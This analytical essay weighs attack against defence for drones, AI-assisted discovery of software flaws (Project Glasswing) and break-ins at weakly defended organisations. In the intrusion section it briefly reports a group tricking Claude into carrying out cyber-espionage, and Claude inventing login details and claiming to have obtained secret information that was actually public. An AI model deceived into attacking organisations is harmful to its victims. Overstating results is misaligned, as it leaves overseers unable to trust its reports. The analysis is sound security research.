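The war also gives some support to the idea that a defender's wealth goes further when there are fewer targets to protect. In June 2026 Ukraine stopped 90.1% of drones and 79% of cruise missiles overall. In the major strikes on Kyiv the rates were 93–96% and 95–100%, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, probably because Ukraine keeps its densest defences around the capital. Russia may also attack Kyiv differently, so the comparison isn't a controlled test.

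Even a concentrated defence fails without suitable interceptors. Few weapons other than Patriots can stop ballistic missiles. Ukraine's interception rate for these missiles averaged 41% in June, by the foundation's count, and fell to zero in the attack of 6 July. The foundation attributes this to a critical shortage of interceptors. The United States and its partners share one limited stock, and the war with Iran had used up more than 1,000 Patriot interceptors, by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's count.

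Russia has the same problem over a much larger territory. Analysts at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, found that Russia has too many potential targets, spread too widely, to defend them all. According to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, which reports their study, Ukraine sends 100 to 150 drones at a well-defended site and about 10 typically arrive. At $20,000 to $80,000 per drone, that is $2 million to $12 million for about ten hits. Ukraine can avoid this cost by attacking sites without air defences, which it has become better at finding.

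### Operation Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service hid 117 small drones in trucks, drove them close to Russian air bases and launched them at parked bombers. Russia's long-range air defences were of little use against drones that took off beside their targets, so few of Russia's interceptors counted towards D.

Estimates of the damage vary widely. Ukraine claimed 41 aircraft damaged or destroyed and losses of up to $7 billion, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025). TechRadar's *One year ago, Ukraine launched Operation Spiderweb to destroy billions of dollars* (2026) gives Russia's figures as 11 aircraft and $26 million. Two US officials quoted in Aviation News' *U.S. Estimates Ukraine Destroyed 10 Russian Warplanes in Weekend Drone Strikes* said up to 20 aircraft were hit and around 10 of those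 destroyed.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) priced the drones at around $2,000 each, or about $234,000 in total. Even on the American estimate of ten military aircraft, this was a tiny sum. But counting only the drones in A badly inflates the investment ratio. Zelenskyy said the operation took more than eighteen months to plan (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Zelensky hails Ukraine’s ‘brilliant operation’ to destroy over 40 Russian military aircraft*, 2025), and a state intelligence service ran it with a secret base inside Russia. One of the five planned strikes failed because the munitions exploded on the way to the target base (Janes, *Operation Spiderweb*, 2025). A small group could buy the drones much more easily than it could match the agents and the preparation.

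The Insider estimates that the strike put 12 to 14 strategic bombers out of service, up to 15% of Russia's known fleet, but reports that Russian air raids intensified afterwards.

### Fewer people per drone

Pilots flew the Spider's Web drones remotely. If every drone needs its own pilot, a group can fly only as many at once as it has trained members, and every member is someone who might reveal the plan. With a 1% chance of this per member, a group of 117 would keep the plan secret 31% of the time, compared with 95% for a group of five. Drones that find their own targets would let five people attack with as many drones as 117 pilots could fly. Autonomous targeting would matter most for attacks on people, vehicles or particular parts of a building, since a drone can already fly to fixed coordinates without a pilot.

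Autonomy wouldn't remove the physical limits on an attack. A group can copy a guidance program at almost no cost, but it has to build or buy every drone, fill it with explosives and get it within range. A hundred drones of the Shahed's size would cost about $3.5 million and carry at least four tonnes of explosives. Smaller drones need less money and explosive, but someone has to bring them close to the target. Each of these steps gives the police a chance to notice the plot. Controls on electronics may help less. Russia has kept obtaining Western parts through other countries despite sanctions, although a small group would lack its network of suppliers.

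Defenders also gain from autonomy, possibly more than attackers do. Trained crews at thousands of sites are expensive, and interceptors that could guard a site without a crew would let the majority cover many more. Yuriy Cherevashenko, a deputy commander of Ukraine's air force, told Reuters that automated guidance had already achieved some head-on interceptions of jet drones. Approaching head-on lets a slower interceptor hit a faster target. He added that the technology needed more work before large-scale use. If it becomes cheap and reliable, the saturation that Garfinkel and Dafoe thought possible for drone swarms would be much closer.

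### How much harm could this do?

Explosive drones can do great harm, but each explodes only once, so the harm grows roughly with the number that get through. A massive Russian bombardment of Kyiv on the night of 20 August 2026 killed 15 people, and The Kyiv Independent reports that the daytime drone attacks that followed killed two more. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026) estimates that about 87 tonnes of explosive got past Ukraine's defences in July, and drones caused 28% of the total destruction. Years of such attacks have killed many civilians and badly damaged the economy, but they haven't destroyed the country, even though Russia can make thousands of drones a month. A group with a hundred drones could commit a massacre or kill a head of government, but it is very hard to see how it could kill most of a population this way.

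A drone or missile can do more harm than its explosives alone would if the strike releases energy stored in the target. RUSI's analysts note that Ukraine often picks sites where flammable or sensitive materials let a few drones cause cascading damage. A refinery fire usually stays within the refinery, but an attack on a large chemical plant or a dam might kill thousands. Such plants and dams are few compared with all the buildings a drone could hit, so a majority that can't defend everything can defend them first.

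Whether the harm stays bounded also depends on what the weapon carries. If a missile has a nuclear warhead, even the rich defender's 0.01 expected hits mean roughly a 1% chance of losing a city, and a drone that spreads a contagious pathogen needs to succeed only once to start an outbreak. With ordinary explosives, a small group would have to succeed repeatedly to do harm on that scale, and after the first attack it would need to get more drones and explosives while the police were searching for it.

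## Finding and fixing unknown software flaws

An attacker can use an explosive drone only once but can exploit a software flaw many times, on every computer that runs the program, until someone fixes it. A zero-day is a flaw that the attacker knows about and the defender doesn't, so named because the developers have had zero days to fix it. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz, used four zero-days in Windows.

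### The zero-day model

Garfinkel and Dafoe model the search for zero-days as a contest between an attacker and everyone who wants the software repaired. The defender is collective, so the attacker loses a flaw if any developer, customer or friendly researcher finds it too. The expected number of zero-days is:

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

N is the number of flaws in the software. A and D are the attacker's and defender's efforts, in units that each yield one flaw on average. The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the fraction is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. The formula uses minimums because neither side can find more than N flaws. It assumes that the two searches are independent, that nobody adds flaws in the meantime, and that the number of flaws each side finds grows in proportion to its effort until none are left.

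Suppose the software has 10,000 flaws and the defender always invests 99 times as much as the attacker:

| Attacker's effort | Defender's effort | Flaws the defender misses | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 990 | 90.1% | 9 |
| 50 | 4,950 | 50.5% | 25 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 1% | 1 |

AI tools that make both sides' searches more productive have the same effect as extra effort by both sides. If both sides start in the first row and AI makes them five times as productive, the attacker goes from 9 zero-days to 25. If it makes them ten times as productive, the attacker ends up with 1. Better tools for everyone help the few until the defender has found half the flaws, and help the many after that.

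With equal efforts, the attacker could expect 2,500 zero-days at the turning point. Outspending the attacker 99 to 1 reduces this worst case by a factor of 99, which still leaves 25 zero-days. The worst case also grows with the number of flaws in the software, and would be about 250 zero-days with 100,000 flaws.

An attacker needs to find far fewer flaws than the defender. If the defender has found 5,000 of the 10,000 flaws, an attacker has to find only two to expect one zero-day, an investment ratio of 2,500. The ratio falls to 99 only when the defender has found 99% of the flaws. Even then, an attacker with 1% of the defender's effort has about a 63% chance of getting at least one zero-day. If the attacker needs only one, the defender has to find very nearly all the flaws.

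In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that defenders gain little by searching for flaws, because an attacker is unlikely to have found the same ones. His argument holds in the first row of the table, where the defender finds 990 flaws but only about one of the attacker's ten is among them. It fails in the last row, where the defender has found nearly all the flaws, almost certainly including those the attacker found.

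### The same flaws, and new ones

Attackers and defenders who use automated tools may find more of the same flaws than people who search in their own ways. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap favours the defender. In the middle row, the attacker finds 50 flaws. If both sides use similar tools, so that the defender is certain to find 40 of those flaws and misses about half of the other ten, the attacker is left with 5 zero-days instead of 25. The defender gets this benefit only if it runs the tool at least as early as the attacker.

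New code has the opposite effect. Suppose the defender has found all 10,000 flaws and then releases a version with 200 new ones. An attacker who searches that version before the defender does can use everything it finds. Saturation therefore lasts only until the next release, unless defenders find flaws as fast as programmers add them. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, reports that AI has helped its developers ship code faster but has not sped up its security team's work in the same way.

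Defenders have an advantage with new code because they can search it for flaws before release, whereas attackers can't search a private program they haven't seen. The advantage is smaller for open-source software, whose code is public, often while programmers are still working on it. Much of the internet depends on open-source software, and volunteers maintain a good deal of it.

### Project Glasswing

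The best test of the model so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access to selected defenders rather than the public. They included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the plan, which included up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. About 150 more organisations joined in June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

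In the model's terms, this was an attempt to raise D before A rose. Anthropic expected other companies to have similar AI models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

Nearly all the figures on results come from Anthropic. After a month, the partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, according to the company's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Outsiders can't check that number because the partners haven't published most of the flaws. Results are better documented for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. The May figures for reports and patches below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which copied them from the company's public dashboard. The November figures come from the public dashboard as Anthropic (2026) last updated it.

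| Open-source flaws, all severities (company figures) | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of reports patched doubled, but the number without a patch also rose, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Between the two dates, maintainers patched a little over three flaws a day while Anthropic reported about 21. At that rate, patching everything already reported would take nearly four years. Some of those reports will never need a patch, but maintainers had not yet received more than 25,000 other candidates.

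### How many of the flaws are real?

By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates and judged 94.2% of them valid. In May, the figure was 90.6% for a smaller group that Claude had rated high or critical. These rates suggest that the model seldom invents a flaw. But Anthropic itself engaged the firms, and its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that "valid" includes flaws that had already been reported or that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Anthropic also sent maintainers 3,225 reports without this check, mostly because the maintainers had asked for them.

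Maintainers have been harder to convince. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet that has more than twenty billion installations. His *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) describes the first Mythos scan of curl's code, which produced five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team accepted one, of low severity. In November, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects sent curl another 45 findings. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the team accepted five of these as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and following the advice in the remaining one would have created the vulnerability it described.

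The two rates can both be right. A reviewer asks whether the fault exists, and 41 of the 45 reports did identify a real fault. A maintainer also asks whether an attacker could get anything out of it. (curl had recently raised its bar for calling something a vulnerability, which lowered the number it accepted.)

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, found a similar gap in severity ratings in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. N in the model should count only flaws that are useful to an attacker, so it may be much smaller than 37,966. A smaller N would help defenders because they would have fewer flaws to find before reaching saturation, but they would also have to spend more of their time sorting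 flaws.

Garrity has also questioned the number of patches. In November, Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings listed 217 as fixed, about a third of the 629 on its dashboard, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic reveals details only some time after a patch, and it counts patches that maintainers released without an advisory, which may explain part of the difference. But outsiders can't confirm this. In June, Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that the company was asking people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason for secrecy, since details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. It publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding so that anyone can check later that the company didn't change the details, but the fingerprints don't yet show how many of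 the findings matter.

### Is any defender close to finding them all?

The model's long-run prediction depends on defenders finding most of the flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thinks this is possible. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, an earlier Claude model led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, and Mythos Preview led to 271 in Firefox 150. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said defects are finite and defenders can "finally find them all".

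The jump from 22 to 271 shows that the first search left many flaws in Firefox unfound. Anyone judging by the earlier model's results would have thought the browser much safer than it was. The 271 may be most of the flaws that remained or a small part of them, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

curl is a useful warning here. Before Mythos, other AI tools had already led to between two and three hundred bug fixes, and Stenberg noticed that new flaws were getting harder to find. A scan of a heavily tested program that finds one minor vulnerability looks like evidence that few remain. But in October curl released fixes for 22 more, including one that Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, called rather significant and that made the team bring the release forward. By November it had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with 188 that it had published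 in its whole history up to May. Most of the new ones were probably minor, and many more people were searching, so this doesn't mean that curl had become less safe. It does mean that a poor haul from one tool says little about how many flaws are left.

Overlap between searches would be better evidence. If two independent searches each find 100 flaws and 50 are the same, the program probably has about 200. If only one is the same, it probably has about 10,000. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. But two similar AI tools aren't independent, so their overlap would make the total look too small.

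The Glasswing data show some overlap in the flaws that different searchers find. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and Stenberg thinks other people would probably have found the same problems in curl if it hadn't asked for the 45 reports. But all these searchers were on the defender's side, and nobody knows how many of the flaws attackers had also found.

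AI could also increase N by finding kinds of flaw that nobody had thought to look for. It does not seem to have done so yet. Mozilla said an elite human researcher could have found every bug it had seen, and Stenberg said in May that AI tools find new instances of familiar errors. If that continues, defenders face a fixed list of flaws, which they can try to shorten by removing whole classes of error. Anthropic suggests rewriting old programs in languages that prevent memory-handling mistakes. Stenberg calculates that such a language would have prevented 14 of curl's 81 vulnerabilities, or 17%. Someone used AI to rewrite curl in one of these languages in about three weeks, but the copy had none of the little over 200 bug fixes that the real project made during that time.

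### Why fixing is slower than finding

In the model, an attacker loses the use of a flaw as soon as a defender finds it. In reality, someone first has to confirm the flaw, then write, test and release a patch. Until then, the flaw is no longer strictly a zero-day, because the defender knows about it, but it is just as useful to the attacker.

This matters a great deal for the 99-to-1 case. Suppose maintainers can patch at most 1,200 of the 10,000 flaws in time, however many reports they receive. In the last row, that is about 12% of what the defender finds, close to the share of Glasswing reports that had a patch by November. The attacker then gets:

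| Attacker's effort | Usable flaws if every find gets a patch | Usable flaws if only 1,200 get a patch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 | 44 |
| 100 | 1 | 88 |

The reversal no longer occurs, and better discovery tools keep helping the attacker, because the defender never repairs the extra flaws it finds. The example is pessimistic in one way, since maintainers can patch the most dangerous flaws first. But it shows that the later, defensive phase depends on how many flaws the defender patches, and a majority that uses its extra resources only to search for flaws may never reach that phase.

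How fast defenders can fix flaws seems to depend mostly on who does the work. Mozilla's own engineers fixed its 271 flaws in the same release. Companies using Anthropic's security product on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, by Anthropic's count. Anthropic says open-source work is slower largely because it usually relies on volunteers, who took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos had found. Some volunteers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

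These volunteers also have to review the code changes people send them. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. Respondents on projects with more than 50 contributors estimated that nearly a third of the changes they received were low-quality or AI-generated. By April 2026, curl had stopped receiving worthless AI security reports, but it was getting more and more good ones, which also take time to read.

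One remedy is to check findings before maintainers see them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Money would help too. According to the Atlantic Council, a think tank, seven organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, gave $12.5 million in March 2026 to help maintainers deal with the reports. Anthropic alone offered eight times as much in credits for using Mythos, although defenders can use those credits to write patches as well as find flaws.

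DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge to test whether AI could fix software flaws as well as find them. In the final, which ended in August 2025, systems built by seven teams had to find and patch flaws in real open-source programs without human help. The organisers had planted 70 flaws. By DARPA's count, the systems found 54 and patched 43 of those, so about 80% of the flaws they found got a working patch. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. In the semi-final a year earlier, the systems had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25% of the planted flaws.

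Machines can therefore patch nearly as many flaws as they find, at least for the kind of flaws organisers plant. The gap between 80% in the contest and 12% in Glasswing probably comes mostly from steps the contest left out. In the contest, an automatic test decided whether a patch worked, and no maintainer had to read it, agree to it or take responsibility for the consequences.

That human check is useful. When Cloudflare let an AI assistant patch its own bugs, some patches fixed the original problem but quietly broke something else. Stenberg says a few of the patches that came with his 45 reports were almost exactly right, but most of the fixes still took human work. Even so, his team had dealt with 30 of the 41 real faults by the time he wrote about them later that month. An active project with experienced maintainers can evidently keep up with a large batch, even if it can't do so every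 week. If AI-written patches become reliable enough for maintainers to accept after a quick look, the limit on patching could rise a lot, and the model's original prediction would be closer to the truth.

### Between the report and the repair

The defenders' own list of unpatched flaws is also a danger. Anthropic, the firms that review its findings and the maintainers together hold details of thousands of them. An attacker who stole the list would learn about these flaws without having to search for them. The more flaws there are waiting to be patched, the more valuable the list is to an attacker.

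Maintainers can get more help with the queue by telling more people about the flaws, but this can also alert attackers. curl has begun to publish many reports before its team has assessed them, so that anyone can comment or offer a fix. This is probably a good trade for the trivial faults that make up most of its reports, but it would be reckless for a serious flaw in a program with twenty billion installations.

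A patch can also reveal the flaw it fixes. In open-source software, anyone can see which lines a patch changed, and a skilled reader may be able to work out what was wrong with them. Attackers who hadn't found the flaw themselves can then use it against any computer whose owner hasn't installed the patch. The industry usually waits 90 days before publishing the details of a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is earlier. Withholding the details slows attackers while users update. But AI that can read a patch quickly weakens this protection, and Anthropic itself says that models like Mythos make such delays more dangerous.

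The majority has little chance of stopping an attacker who is still searching for flaws. A small group can study a copy of an open-source program on its own computers, and nobody will notice because the group never touches anyone else's network. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can watch for customers who use it to find flaws, but Anthropic said in May that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware avoids this monitoring altogether.

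The harm a zero-day can do depends on how widely people use the program and what it protects. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on the software of most of the partners that joined in June could affect more than 100 million people. That estimate assumes the attack succeeds. An attacker with one zero-day usually still has to get past other defences to do that much damage, and most of the flaws that curl's maintainers confirmed would fall far short of allowing it. But popular software gives an attacker reach that no drone has, because a single flaw exposes all its users at once. The majority can also protect all of them with a single patch, if the users install it.

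## Break-ins at organisations with weak defences

Many users leave patches uninstalled for weeks or months. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite British government figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks of release. Only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), and 19% had given their staff any cybersecurity training in the past year.

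Murphy and Stone call companies like these, which run old software, employ few security staff and change slowly, trailing-edge organisations. Gartner, a research firm, projected $213 billion of cybersecurity spending for 2025, but organisations spend very unequal amounts. An attacker who can choose among them has to beat only the one they choose, so D in the success function is what that organisation has spent, plus any help from others, such as free patches.

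Even a rich organisation can fail to use a free patch. In March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, announced a serious flaw in it. The US Department of Homeland Security warned Equifax, a credit reporting agency. Equifax's staff patched the flaw within days but missed one application in an old part of the network. Chinese state hackers entered through that application in May and took records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed at the end of July. Years earlier, an internal audit had recommended automatic patching tools and an accurate inventory of systems, but the company hadn't put either in place.

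### Advantages on each side

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collects nine arguments that defenders have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that attackers do, and considers how AI might change each one.

Defenders design their own networks and can record almost anything that happens on them. They can also use a powerful AI model to search a gigabyte of their own software for flaws. An intruder who tried this on the victim's computers, or copied the software elsewhere to do it, would risk being detected.

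Most intrusions also take many steps. After getting in, the intruder usually has to gain wider permissions, move to other machines and find something worth taking or destroying. If there are ten steps and the defender has a 10% chance of catching each one, the intruder completes all ten only 35% of the time, compared with 90% if the chance is 1%. Monitoring can therefore make a great difference, but someone has to read the alerts. Large companies employ people to do this around the clock, which small companies can't afford.

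Defenders greatly outnumber attackers because nearly everyone has something to protect. Defenders also share what they learn, so once one victim identifies a new piece of malicious software, antivirus programs can block it for everyone else.

Attackers choose the target, the goal and the time. They can wait until a newly announced flaw leaves many organisations exposed, or attack a power grid in the coldest week of winter. They need to succeed only once, although each failed attempt may reveal their tools. Defenders have to keep their systems running throughout, and often need approval before changing anything.

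Being able to choose among targets helps only an attacker who doesn't care which organisation it breaks into. If one organisation in a hundred is easy to enter, a criminal who tries ten thousand will find about a hundred victims, however good the average defence is. But a group that wants to shut down a particular power station has to get past that station's defences.

Lohn concludes that AI won't favour attackers or defenders in every respect. It may let attackers prepare an intrusion in weeks instead of months, although one slow step can still delay the whole campaign. It may also bring more attackers and more attempts. If attempts become ten times as frequent, defenders must cut the success rate to a tenth of its previous level to keep the number of break-ins the same.

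But AI could also give small organisations the expertise they lack. If expert-level AI became widely available, Lohn thinks every organisation could protect itself about as well as the largest companies do, and small ones might even become harder targets because they have a smaller attack surface. Defenders may also gain more from speed than attackers, who are already fast, because many defenders are slow to install patches. Attackers could still choose their targets, and this would help them most while some organisations are much slower than others to adopt the new defences.

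### Why attackers left slow organisations alone

Murphy and Stone argue that a shortage of attackers, more than good defence, has kept most weak organisations safe. Many steps of an attack needed skilled people, who could often earn a comfortable living at software companies instead and risked arrest if they turned to crime. If they carried out 10,000 attacks a year on a million weak organisations, each organisation would face a 1% risk of attack a year, and managers who neglected security would usually get away with it.

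The cost of an attack also protected organisations. Suppose an attempt on a small firm has a 5% chance of earning a $20,000 ransom, so it is worth $1,000 on average. If the attempt takes $3,000 worth of a skilled hacker's time, the attacker can expect to lose money. If AI cuts the cost to $100, the firm becomes a profitable target even though its defences haven't changed. The firm doesn't need perfect security to make attacks unprofitable again. Reducing the chance of success to 0.1% would lower the average value of an attempt to $20, which is less than the $100 it costs.

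Murphy and Stone argue that AI weakens all these protections. It does much of the work, so each attack takes less effort. It can guide people with little technical knowledge through an attack, so more people can attempt one. It may also make attackers harder to identify, because investigators look for personal habits and reused tools, which AI-written attacks may lack. Lohn is less sure about this, since motives, servers and intercepted messages would still provide clues, and AI could help investigators combine them.

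Slow organisations also have less time to react. Murphy and Stone report that one of the pair used an AI model as old as Claude Sonnet 3.5 to exploit several serious published flaws within hours. If attackers can work that fast, an organisation that takes two months to install a patch is exposed for nearly all of that time.

Murphy and Stone accept that AI will also help defenders, and expect defenders to eventually gain a decisive advantage in spotting intruders. AI that kept an inventory of every system would probably have found Equifax's forgotten application. But each company has to fit such tools to its own network, and trailing-edge organisations tend to increase security spending only after an attack. If a wave of attacks hits many of them at once, they will all compete for the same scarce specialists, and the repairs may take years.

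Murphy and Stone advise organisations to give one senior person the authority to order security changes, list every system, and measure how long patches take to reach all of them. They also advise organisations to use AI to review their own code, and to check a supplier's security record before buying its software. Because customers bear much of the cost of a data breach, Murphy and Stone want governments to set a minimum legal standard and let people sue a company that falls short of it and loses their data. They also propose subsidised security audits for small organisations, which may not know about such a law. These remedies seem sensible, but they all take time, and attacks may multiply faster than organisations can reform.

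### AI-assisted intrusions so far

A case from early 2026 closely matches Murphy and Stone's prediction. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes an individual or small group with limited technical skill that used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls, the devices that control traffic into a network. The firewalls were in over 55 countries, and the campaign took less than six weeks. The attackers got in where the owner had left a firewall's controls open to the internet with a weak password and no two-factor authentication. They did not exploit any flaws in the firewalls.

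AI helped these attackers reach many targets but did little to make their attacks more sophisticated. AWS found that they mostly failed when they tried anything beyond the simplest attacks, and that they left well-defended networks for easier ones. They also stored their plans and their victims' data on a server that anyone could read. Two-factor authentication, which requires no AI, would probably have kept them out of most of the firewalls.

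More skilled attackers have got more out of AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state tricked Claude into attacking about thirty organisations. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The group broke into only a small number of its targets, and Claude sometimes invented login details or claimed to have obtained secret information that was actually public.

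The cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) are more alarming. Criminals went from one stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. Anthropic concludes that AI has collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored groups and individuals. That seems too strong given the AWS case, although AI models improved during the year. Anthropic also chose the most notable cases it had found, so they don't show what a typical attacker can do.

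Controlled tests give a better measure of what the models themselves can do. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, about 20 hours' work for human experts. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, The Decoder reported. In a later round, the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. It also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had managed before.

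With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck. The trend across many tasks is clearer. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two newer models substantially exceeded both trends.

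These tests leave out part of a real intrusion, because the model started with access to the network. AISI's summary, in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, also describes the networks as vulnerable. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a 60% completion rate would mean about 98.4% success at each step. An extra 5% chance of catching the intruder at each step would cut the completion rate from 60% to about 12%. An AI system that does well in the simulation could therefore still do badly against an organisation that monitors its network, but many organisations with weak defences do not monitor theirs.

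*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, September 2026) reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. Martin gives no figures for either, but the lack of a visible rise in attacks is some evidence against Murphy and Stone, who in August 2025 expected many more attacks in the near future.

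Other explanations are possible. Attackers may not have had the best models, since Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos-class models. Some victims may not know yet that they were broken into, since Equifax took eleven weeks to discover its own break-in. A rise would also be hard to interpret, because RUSI points out that the most serious incidents in Britain had already increased by 50% in the year before the government's 2025 cyber review. Its analysis doesn't attribute that increase to AI.

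### Can defenders use AI agents as freely?

Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), expects AI-enabled attacks to grow because defenders can't use AI agents as freely as attackers can. According to Martin, Chismon argues that AI is good at tasks with clear feedback, which attackers get because an exploit either works or doesn't. Defensive work often lacks that feedback, since a quiet month may mean that the defences worked or that nobody attacked.

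Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. A criminal can try an agent on a thousand organisations, so it is still useful if it fails 99 times in 100. A defensive agent makes changes to systems that its organisation needs every day, and even if it gets 99% of them right, it has about a 40% chance of breaking something within fifty changes. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted businesses in many sectors, with no attacker involved. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it, which slows the defence.

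This is a strong argument about changes to live systems, but much defensive work doesn't involve changing them. AI can search code for flaws or test a patch on a copy of the network without putting the business at risk. Chismon himself recommends starting with low-risk tasks, such as summarising reports of new threats for human analysts. Failure can also set attackers back, since a spy who sets off an alarm may lose months of preparation.

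Some of Chismon's colleagues sound more hopeful. Witts (2026), in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead" Of Threats*, quotes Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, on how AI helps find flaws. The British government has used AI to find some flaws that would previously have taken weeks or months to find. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes joint work with the NCSC and covers ways to use AI to strengthen systems and detect threats. Britain also plans a national system of defensive agents called Cyber Shield.

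The hopeful officials and Chismon may each be right about different organisations. A company with experienced security staff can let AI propose hundreds of changes and have people check the risky ones, but a company with no security staff must either do without the help or risk an outage. Project Glasswing gave AI to selected defenders, but the organisations that most need help are often the least able to supervise the AI.

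### When would a break-in become a catastrophe?

In 2017 a program called WannaCry encrypted the files on hundreds of thousands of computers and demanded ransoms. It spread by itself, so the damage far exceeded the attackers' effort and reward. Losses exceeded $4 billion, while the victims paid only about $250,000. The program infected computers whose owners hadn't installed a patch that Microsoft had released two months earlier. It badly disrupted Britain's National Health Service for a day, and would have done much more damage if a security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, hadn't intervened.

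A society can absorb many losses of this kind. A hospital, for example, can work on paper for a day. To kill people on a catastrophic scale, a cyberattack would probably have to stop electricity, water or medical care over a large area for longer than people could manage with stored supplies and manual work, for instance by leaving a region without clean water for a month.

Many organisations are very unlikely to fail at once if their failures are independent. Suppose a national blackout requires ten power companies to fail in the same week, and each has a 10% chance of failing that week. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on one supplier, and an attacker who controls it can shut them all down, then an attacker with a 10% chance of taking control of the supplier has a 10% chance of causing the blackout.

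An attacker could also enter the ten companies one at a time, stay hidden and strike them all on the same day. Lohn notes that states prepare this way during peacetime because intrusions take a long time. If each intrusion has a 20% chance of being discovered before that day, all ten stay hidden only about 11% of the time, and a single discovery may warn the other companies. AI agents that rebuild malicious software after every detection would improve the attacker's odds.

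Shared suppliers are a harder problem because they are also one of the best protections for organisations with weak defences. A cloud provider can patch its software for all its customers at once, and usually has much better security staff than they do. But in one of Anthropic's cases, criminals broke into a single software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Moving small organisations onto a few well-defended suppliers should reduce ordinary break-ins, but could make it more likely that many organisations are compromised at once.

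How long the failure lasts depends largely on what the defenders can restore. An organisation with secure backups can often rebuild its computers, which is probably why the attackers in the AWS case went after backup servers. Destroyed machinery would take longer to replace. Lohn also warns that automation can remove the option of manual control. Nobody can drive an autonomous car that has no steering wheel, and the staff of an automated plant may forget how to run it themselves.

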